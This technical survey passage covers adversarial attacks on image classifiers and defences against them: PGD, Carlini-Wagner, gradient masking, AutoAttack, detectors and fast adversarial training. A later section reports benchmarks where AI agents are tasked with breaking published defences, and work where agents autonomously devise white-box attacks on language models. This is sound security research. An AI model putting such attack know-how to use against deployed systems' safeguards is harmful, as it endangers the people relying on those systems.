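*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore starts its attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), from a random point in the box of allowed images. PGD takes repeated sign steps like FGSM's and moves each result back to the nearest allowed point. For an ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping each pixel to its allowed range. The attacker can run PGD from many starting points and keep the image with the highest loss.

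Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to see how much the starting point matters. For each image, the runs ended far apart but reached nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better, though they could not rule out rare maxima with higher loss. Some of the adversarial perturbations they found pointed against the gradient at the original image, which is the only gradient FGSM uses.

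They also ran FGSM and PGD on the same networks, which they had trained on PGD images. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 98.8 |
| FGSM | 56.1 | 95.6 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 | not reported |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 | not reported |
| PGD, 40 steps | not reported | 93.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps | not reported | 91.8 |
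| PGD, 100 steps, best of 20 starts | not reported | 89.3 |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM overstated robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. The gap on MNIST was smaller in percentage points, but the strongest PGD attack caused more than twice as many errors as FGSM (10.7% against 4.4%).

Mądry and colleagues point to a more extreme case, in which Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7 in 2015. An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier has to give these identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it would be right about 10% of the time.

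### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the size of the box and raises the loss as far as it can. Carlini and Wagner returned to the older problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label t, and they replaced the usual loss with one based on the margin. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(highest score of any class other than t − score of t, −κ)

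The function f falls to zero when the score for class t equals the highest score among the other classes. With κ = 0, raising t's score further does not reduce f. With a larger κ, the search continues until t leads by κ, which gives a more confident wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds and try several starting points. To keep pixel values valid without clipping, they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w.

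They chose f after comparing seven loss functions. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the score of the target class rises almost linearly, but its softmax probability stays nearly flat and then rises sharply. For the usual loss, they measured an average slope of about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example. No single c suits both slopes, because a value large enough to start the search makes it overshoot the closest adversarial examples later.

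Carlini and Wagner also built an ℓ∞ version, which penalises only the values that have changed by more than a threshold and lowers the threshold step by step. They tested it and earlier attacks on two undefended networks, using randomly chosen target labels. They tried FGSM with many values of ε and counted a failure only when none worked.

| Attack | MNIST: success | MNIST: average ℓ∞ change | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: average ℓ∞ change |
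|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42% | 0.26 | 51% | 0.029 |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 0.19 | 100% | 0.014 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.013 |

For the hardest target label, FGSM failed on every MNIST digit and on 99% of the CIFAR-10 images, while the other two attacks always succeeded. On these networks, most of the improvement came from taking many steps. The choice of loss made a larger difference on networks with a defence.

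### Defensive distillation and saturated outputs

Carlini and Wagner tested defensive distillation, a defence that had appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender first trains a network whose softmax divides all scores by a constant T, called the temperature. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce the first one's output probabilities, again at temperature T. When the second network goes into use, the defender sets the temperature back to 1.

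During training, the second network compensates for the division by producing scores about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner used T = 100 and measured an average total score size of 482, against 5.8 without distillation. If an ordinary network scores the correct class 5 points above the runner-up, softmax gives the runner-up about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the correct class's probability. A lead of 500 points reduces this ratio to e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is far too small for a standard 32-bit format to hold. The computer then rounds the runner-up's probability to 0 and the correct class's to 1, so the gradient of the loss becomes exactly 0 and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

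Distilled models still had adversarial examples very close to the original images. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the scores directly, succeeded on 100% of images. For random targets, distillation raised the average ℓ∞ change it needed from 0.16 to 0.18 on MNIST and from 0.013 to 0.023 on CIFAR-10. Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that the model's gradients are misleading for attacks although adversarial examples still exist.

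Rounding alone does not explain FGSM's failure here. Dividing the scores by T before softmax restores usable gradients, and Carlini and Wagner note that this repairs the 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues. FGSM still failed with this correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Masking by non-differentiable steps and randomness

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued for white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set.

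Several defences masked the gradient with a step that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero, and where a digit flips, the slope is undefined. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer but substituted a smooth ramp to compute the gradient, a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a defence only cleans the image and returns something close to the input, the attacker can use an even simpler substitute and compute the gradient as though the cleaning step had done nothing.

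Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. The BPDA attack reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy in the same study, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

A defence can also make gradients unreliable by adding randomness. Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of a network's units at random each time it classifies an image, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Its designers had tested it only with a single step along the gradient. Athalye and colleagues used a multi-step attack and averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

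The remaining cause is very long computation, because backpropagation through many repeated operations can make gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one nearby before classifying it. Its designers considered an attack through the whole system impractical and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but BPDA lowered it to 9%. Attackers can also use reparameterisation, which rewrites the image as the output of a differentiable function whose images pass through the cleaning step unchanged, and searches over that function's inputs. Defense-GAN, a similar system for MNIST, was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time.

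They also listed five results that should make an evaluator suspect masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack. The multi-step attack has probably got stuck, since it should be the stronger of the two.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. With unlimited changes, an attacker can erase the original picture completely.
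- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points in the box, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

One of these signs had already appeared in the thermometer encoding experiments. Adversarial images made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, below the 80% that the designers measured with their own white-box attack.

A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers came to treat it as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against this practice, focusing on defences that inject random noise into the network.

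### AutoAttack

An evaluator using PGD still has to make several choices, and poor ones make a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame two of them, a fixed step size and the usual loss. Their AutoAttack removes these choices by running four attacks that need no tuning, and it counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. Running several attacks helps even when their success rates are similar, because two attacks that each break half of the images may break different halves.

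The first member, APGD-CE, is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε to explore the box. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best image so far. APGD-CE uses the usual loss and counts any wrong label as a success.

APGD-DLR is there to deal with saturated outputs. It uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

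DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest rival score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5, so scaling up a network's scores does not flatten this loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss, aiming at each of nine wrong labels in turn.

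FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the attack succeeds if that perturbation is within ε. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and each target class as a flat surface and moves the input towards it. Because it uses gradients of the class scores instead of the usual loss, it can still help on some models where that loss is flat.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image, keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

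Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that give the same answer each time they classify the same image. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The table shows how much a model's measured accuracy can differ across the four attacks. It covers a version of the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, two CIFAR-10 defences from 2020, one by Pang and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues, and a 2019 MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

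| Model | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Taghanaki (MNIST) | 98.86 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 64.25 |

The three gradient attacks gave similar results on Mądry and colleagues' network, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was weaker, as one would expect without masking. Pang and colleagues' model would have looked robust if tested with APGD-CE alone, which had almost no effect, but APGD-DLR and FAB each fooled it on every image. On Xiao and colleagues' model, FAB had no effect and Square Attack was stronger than all three gradient attacks.

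Croce and Hein confirmed that saturation had weakened ordinary PGD against another model, by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of the model's gradient was zero, and PGD became far more effective once they divided the model's scores by a constant. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

### Detectors and adaptive attacks

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious images. FGSM is a particularly weak test of a detector. It changes most pixel values by exactly ε, and a detector that has learned to recognise this regular pattern may miss images from other attacks.

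A defence, with or without a detector, needs testing with an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues define this as an attack built after the defence is complete that makes full use of knowledge about it and is restricted only by the threat model. To get past a detector, the attacker needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector gives a low alarm score. If the detector is differentiable, the attacker can combine the two goals in one loss and run PGD on it. If it is not, BPDA or a gradient-free search may work.

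Detectors have done poorly under such tests. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. One of the studies they cite, a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner, bypassed ten detection methods.

A defence may survive its designers' own attack only because that attack is weak. One of the seven masked defences from ICLR 2018 was also a detector, which used local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure based on an input's distances to its neighbours. Its designers built an adaptive attack, and when the attack failed, they took this as evidence that the detector was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues found that the detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples, the kind that the Carlini-Wagner attack produces with a large κ, even when the attacker ignored the detector.

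Newer detectors often test batches of images instead of single ones. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian et al., 2026) compares the classifier's features for a batch of incoming images with those for a stored set of clean ones. It measures how widely the features spread and how they respond to random noise, and raises an alarm if the two sets differ by more than random regrouping of the images would explain. This limits the rate of false alarms on clean batches. In the paper's experiments, the method detected nearly every batch of ten adversarial images at ε = 4/255.

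Zhou and colleagues report that an earlier detector based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, is vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They say their own method withstood an adaptive attack. But its alarm applies to the whole batch without identifying the altered images, and a harmless change in the incoming pictures can also set it off.

### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

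Diffusion models are also used for purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it in the hope of removing the perturbation too. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes 2025 work in which Kassis and colleagues traced much of this defence's apparent strength to faulty testing. Earlier evaluations had computed incorrect gradients through the many denoising steps and had purified each image only once, although the process is random. With correct gradients and proper sampling, the robustness collapsed, even when the defence purified an image repeatedly and took a majority vote. A second group independently confirmed the result. Athalye and colleagues had identified the same two causes, randomness and long computation, in 2018.

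Masking can also arise in methods not designed to hide gradients. Talluri reports a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a widely used form of robust training, can produce networks whose gradients mislead attacks. This happens with some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty strength, and it makes the networks' measured robustness too high.

AutoAttack has weaknesses as well. Talluri describes a newer attack, Margin Decomposition, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It addresses imbalanced gradients, which occur when one of the two scores in the margin has a much larger gradient than the other. An attack on the margin then mostly follows the larger gradient and may go in a poor direction.

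Papers on new defences now often include checks for gradient masking. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) trained a network of coupled oscillators without adversarial examples. Because the oscillators start in a random state for each image, the team used the version of AutoAttack for random models and averaged gradients over 20 draws. They report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They also tested the network against PGD with 10 to 100 steps, Square Attack, and adversarial images made on another network. Together, these tests check for several of the five warning signs.

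The result is hard to judge until other researchers have attacked the network with methods designed for it. Habibi and colleagues compare the network with DiffPure, a purification defence based on a diffusion model, which scored 71.29% under the same version of AutoAttack. The robustness of this type of defence collapsed when Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients, so a high score on this test has already proved misleading for one kind of random defence.

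### Can AI agents break published defences?

Adaptive attacks take expert labour because someone has to study each defence and work out why standard attacks fail on it. AutoAdvExBench measures how much of this work AI agents (language models that write and run code on their own) can do. Carlini and colleagues started from more than 600,000 papers and ended with 51 working implementations of real defences. Most of the code they tried would not run after a few hours of effort. They added 24 defences from a self-study course that reimplements published ideas in simple, readable code.

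The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within a fixed ℓ∞ limit, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues divided the task into four stages, with FGSM as a diagnostic in the third. The table shows how many of the 51 real defences got through each stage with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences in the March 2025 version of the study.

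| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and obtain class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the computation differentiable | 22 |
| Show with FGSM that the gradient is a useful direction | 13 |
| Extend FGSM to a multi-step attack that meets the success criterion | 11 |

More than half of the failures came before the agent had any gradient to use. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of the TensorFlow software library, largely because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Other failures involved masking. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave it no useful direction. When FGSM worked and PGD did not, the agent never went on to identify masked gradients as the cause and repair them.

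Clean code made the task much easier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. In the conference version of July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, while several agents combined broke 87% and 37%. Some implementations were simplified or had poorly chosen settings, so breaking one does not always discredit the original paper. A failed attack is even weaker evidence of robustness, since many agents never got the defence to run.

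Those scores come from models now more than a year old. By March 2026, agents could also improve on existing attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly proposed, coded and tested new white-box attacks, building on earlier attempts without human help. Their best algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though the targets were language models, not image classifiers.

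## Can a network be made robust by training on FGSM images?

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against its current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed using FGSM for this because the L-BFGS attack of 2013 was too slow to run throughout training. An FGSM image needs only one extra gradient computation, so training takes about twice as long as usual. Networks trained this way usually resist FGSM, but early attempts to make them resist multi-step attacks mostly failed.

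### The 2014 experiments

The training objective of Goodfellow and colleagues gives half the weight to the clean image and half to its FGSM version:

½ J(x, y) + ½ J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

The equal weights on the clean and adversarial losses were a first guess that worked well enough that the researchers didn't tune them. Training recomputes the FGSM step each time it uses an image, so the attack is based on the network's current weights.

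On MNIST, training on FGSM images lowered a maxout network's error on clean test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged each layer from 240 to 1,600 units and used the error on adversarial validation images, instead of clean ones, to decide when to stop training. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and misclassified 1.14% of test digits. With adversarial training, four of five runs ended at 0.77% and one at 0.83%, an average of 0.782%, or about 16 fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits than the original network made. This was the best published result for networks that use no information about which pixels are neighbours, though it was statistically indistinguishable from another method's 0.79%.

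The error on FGSM images fell much further, from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so its confidence was little help in spotting mistakes. The trained network's error was slightly higher on FGSM images made on the original network (19.6%) than on those made on the trained network itself. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, but a gap of 1.7 percentage points is weak evidence.

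### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on noisy digits, to check that the direction of the perturbation mattered. The error on FGSM images was 86.2% after training with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Without a defence, it was 89.4%.

Training on random noise doesn't make a network robust because the noise's effects on a score mostly cancel. In the earlier linear example for MNIST, FGSM moved the score 28 times as far as random changes typically did, so training on noise would almost never include a shift as large as the one FGSM causes. Noise often lowers the loss, which makes the training image easier to classify. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as picking out the few noisy versions of an image that are hardest to classify.

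### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM images. It classified 76.6% of clean photographs correctly, but 88.7% of FGSM photographs at ε = 8/255. This looked suspicious, because an attack should lower accuracy rather than raise it.

This happened because FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation. In the logistic regression example, the pattern added to a 3 is the negative of the one added to a 7, so a network flexible enough to recognise the two patterns can get the label from them and ignore the digit. Perturbations for deep networks vary more, but Kurakin and colleagues believe they remain simple and predictable enough for a network to recognise. They call this label leaking, and define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it.

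The 2014 MNIST network was later found to leak 79 of 10,000 labels at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leak because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

The leak disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with a single step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Accuracy at ε = 8/255 was then 73.4%, a little below the 77.3% on clean photographs. But the network was still not robust. At ε = 16/255, a network trained in this way classified about 74% of single-step images correctly but only 1.5% of images from the multi-step version of the same attack, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network.

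### How training can weaken the attack

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained why a network can fail against multi-step attacks even without label leaking. The loss on FGSM images can be low for two reasons. Either no image in the box has a high loss, which is what the defender wants, or high-loss images exist but FGSM does not find them. Training on FGSM images rewards both outcomes equally. A network can reach the second by learning a loss surface that curves sharply near each training image, so that the slopes there no longer point towards the high-loss images.

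Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST with several networks trained at ε = 0.3. To avoid label leaking, they computed the training attacks from the network's predicted label. The table gives the percentage of errors under three attacks. The second attack takes a small random step before the gradient step, to leave the bent region. The third uses FGSM images made on other, undefended networks.

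| Network trained on FGSM images | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | Strongest transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | 2.2 | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| Two convolutional layers, tanh units | 3.7 | 17.1 | 29.3 |
| Three convolutional layers | 4.3 | 40.6 | 17.9 |
| Three convolutional layers, input dropout | 11.6 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Four fully connected hidden layers | 25.5 | 47.5 | 32.1 |

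A random step made the attack several times as effective against the first three networks, even though the step uses no knowledge of the network. Input dropout, which deletes random pixels during training, prevented this increase in one design, probably because it made the training images more varied. It helped little in the other designs.

Tramèr and colleagues also compared the loss after FGSM with the loss after a strong multi-step attack. For the first network in the table, FGSM reached 17% of the stronger attack's loss before adversarial training and about 0% afterwards. On ImageNet, the average gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17 with adversarial training, so a flat loss surface does not explain the drop there. Undefended networks also easily classified FGSM images made on the adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Adversarial training had made FGSM produce weak perturbations without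 teaching the networks to resist strong ones.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. It takes some of the training images from attacks on other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network being trained cannot weaken those attacks. For the first MNIST network, the highest error on transferred images fell from 10.8% to 6.6%, while the error on FGSM images made with its own weights rose from 2.2% to 7.0%. The method protects mainly against black-box attackers. Mądry and colleagues objected that an attacker who has the weights can still reliably break such networks with PGD.

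### The min-max objective and PGD training

Mądry and colleagues chose to strengthen the attack used in training. They wrote the goal as a minimum over the weights θ of a maximum over the perturbation δ:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The defender minimizes the largest loss that an attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation, which is the inner maximum. If the loss is small at the true inner maximum, no allowed perturbation fools the network. FGSM training fits the same formula but roughly approximates the inner maximum with a single linear step.

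For each batch of images, the training loop has three steps.

1. Move every image to a random point in its box.
2. Run PGD against the current weights for a fixed number of steps.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images.

The third step treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. If δ is an exact maximiser, the gradient of the loss at x + δ gives a direction that lowers the maximum loss. An FGSM image is usually not the maximiser, so lowering the loss there may not lower the maximum. PGD only comes close to the maximum, and networks whose functions have kinks do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

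The networks in the earlier comparison of FGSM and PGD were trained this way, with 40 PGD steps at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and seven at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Under the strongest PGD attacks, their accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, which in 2017 was far better than previous results against comparable attacks. Training on FGSM images at the same limits produced no robustness to PGD, though it could work at smaller limits, where the loss is closer to linear. PGD training also required larger networks. The smallest ones gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify clean images.

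The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks, because simple rounding protects a network almost as well. Tramèr and colleagues rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing it to a network trained without adversarial examples. At ε ≤ 0.3, an attacker can change the rounded value of at most 6% of the pixels in an average digit. The network's error under a multi-step attack was at most 11.4%, compared with 10.7% for the PGD-trained network. No equally simple defense is known for photographs.

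PGD training is slow because every attack step needs its own gradient. With seven steps, each batch takes eight gradient computations instead of one, and with 40 steps it takes 41. The original PGD training on CIFAR-10 took 4,966 minutes on a single graphics card, almost three and a half days.

### The return of FGSM

That timing comes from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020). *Fast is better than free* showed that FGSM training can work after a small change. Their version starts from a random point in the box, takes one sign step of size α and clips the total change to between −ε and ε. Tramèr and colleagues had also used a random start, but with a more restricted choice of starting points and a different step size.

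The table shows how much these details matter on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Wong and colleagues tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, α = 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation, α = 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 | 12.2 |
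| FGSM from a random point, α = 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random point, α = 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random point, α = 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues describe their method as just as effective as PGD training. It matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD, but PGD training with the same modern settings scored 4.6 points higher.

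Wong and colleagues used FGSM to train a network to 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original PGD training. Most of that saving came from lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which reduces the number of passes through the data. With both techniques, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so switching to FGSM made training a little less than three times as fast.

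The evidence for real robustness is stronger on MNIST, because Wong and colleagues used exact verification. This method proves whether any allowed change to an image can fool the network, and it does not depend on the gradients. They trained small networks at ε = 0.3 but could verify them only at ε = 0.1, where the verified accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

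The two zeros in the CIFAR-10 table are examples of what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD builds up normally for a while and then suddenly vanishes, even on the training images. Regular PGD tests on a small batch of training images can catch the collapse. Stopping the first failed run at that point produced a network with 38.86% robust accuracy but only 71.14% clean accuracy.

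In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with plain FGSM. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, a single pass through the training images. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the fall took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

A network trained on FGSM images can lose its robustness to PGD without any sign of it in an ordinary training log. In one run, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and the network continued to resist FGSM. Accuracy measured with a three-step PGD attack was also misleading, as it rose to 86%. The images with the smallest margins tended to lose their robustness first.

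The only early sign of the collapse was a growing difference in direction between the training attack's perturbation and that of ten-step PGD. Pan measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

### Gradients that turn inside the box

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trace the problem to gradients that change direction within the allowed region. The earlier two-value example shows how this defeats a single step. Its slopes are 1 and 0.1 at the original image but 0.5 and −0.4 at (0.25, 0.25), and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.71. At the corner (1, 1), where FGSM ends up, the slopes are −1 and −1.9, so the gradient points away from the direction that FGSM followed, and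 its cosine with the original gradient is −0.55.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for such turns to the training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓJ(x, y), ∇ₓJ(x + η, y))]

Here η is a random point in the box and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero when the two gradients are parallel. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting in their experiments, including at larger values of ε, and narrowed the gap to PGD training. But lowering the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which made training take about three times as long as FGSM training and cancelled much of the time saved over PGD training.

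Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helps because training needs perturbations from the whole box, not only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion hold that it helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller, which keeps it where the linear approximation is better. The arithmetic fits both accounts. If we ignore the limits of the pixel range, plain FGSM changes each value by ε. A random start followed by a step of ε changes it by 0.75ε on average, and a step of 1.25ε raises the average to 0.86ε. With a step of 2ε, clipping always puts the result in a corner, so the change is ε again, and training collapsed at this setting.

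### Newer explanations and remedies

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a 2025 paper, links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few input values. It proposes replacing the ℓ∞ step with an ℓp step and adjusting p to the concentration of the gradient, so that values with small slopes change less than they do under FGSM. The method prevented the collapse in every configuration tested at ε = 8/255 and took 1.02 times as long as plain FGSM training.

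A second explanation resembles label leaking. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. On this view, the network learns to rely on a trigger in the training perturbations instead of on the picture, so it is not robust to perturbations without the trigger, such as those from PGD.

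Pan looked at the weights instead. Many training programs also keep a running average of recent weights, and in Pan's experiments the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy against PGD attacks throughout the collapse. Pan then moved the network's weights in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss hardly changes, almost nothing in training pushes the weights back, and Pan describes the collapse as a sideways drift caused by random variation between batches.

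Randomness alone cannot explain how the weights drift in plain FGSM training. Pan found that the drift has a persistent direction, which can eventually move the average of the weights too. Something is therefore pushing the weights towards the collapsed state. One candidate is the reward for weak attacks that Tramèr and colleagues described.

Other remedies change the training attack but leave the cause unexplained. *SORA* (2026) sorts many of them into two groups, randomisation and adaptive step sizes. In the first group, N-FGSM uses more random noise and does not clip the result to the box. In the second, one method sets the step size for each image according to how closely the initial noise matches the gradient. Other researchers penalise "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it.

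### How close is single-step training to PGD training?

Published scores for these methods are hard to compare because researchers use different networks and training schedules. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18 network with each of about twenty methods for 100 epochs, without extra data. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, each averaged over three runs.

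| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 117 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 49 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 43 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 32 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 32 |
| FGSM, no random start | 69.17 | 37.28 | 33 |

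NuAT penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and altered images, and LIET removes information about the label from the training attack. Both take less than half as long as PGD training with weight averaging and come within half a point of it. They beat PGD training without averaging by more than five points, but that comparison is unfair because both single-step methods use averaging.

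Plain FGSM training scores 37.28% instead of zero because the benchmark keeps the weights from the epoch with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. Training with Wong and colleagues' random start is unreliable over 100 epochs, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points in AutoAttack accuracy between runs, compared with 0.15 for LIET.

Pan's own method comes closest to PGD training. It penalises differences between clean and altered images in two ways. It also resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Four runs averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, within random variation of the 50.49% for PGD training. Each run took 63 minutes, longer than NuAT or LIET but about half as long as PGD training.

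The evidence that the reset prevents collapse is weaker. Two of four runs collapsed to about 7.5% without the reset and none of four did with it, but it was triggered in only one of those four. Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. In another run, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 triggered the reset one epoch too late, and the run ended at 7.94%. Plain FGSM training reached only 38.34% with the reset because its average had drifted too. Pan co-authored both LIET and the benchmark, so an independent replication would be useful.

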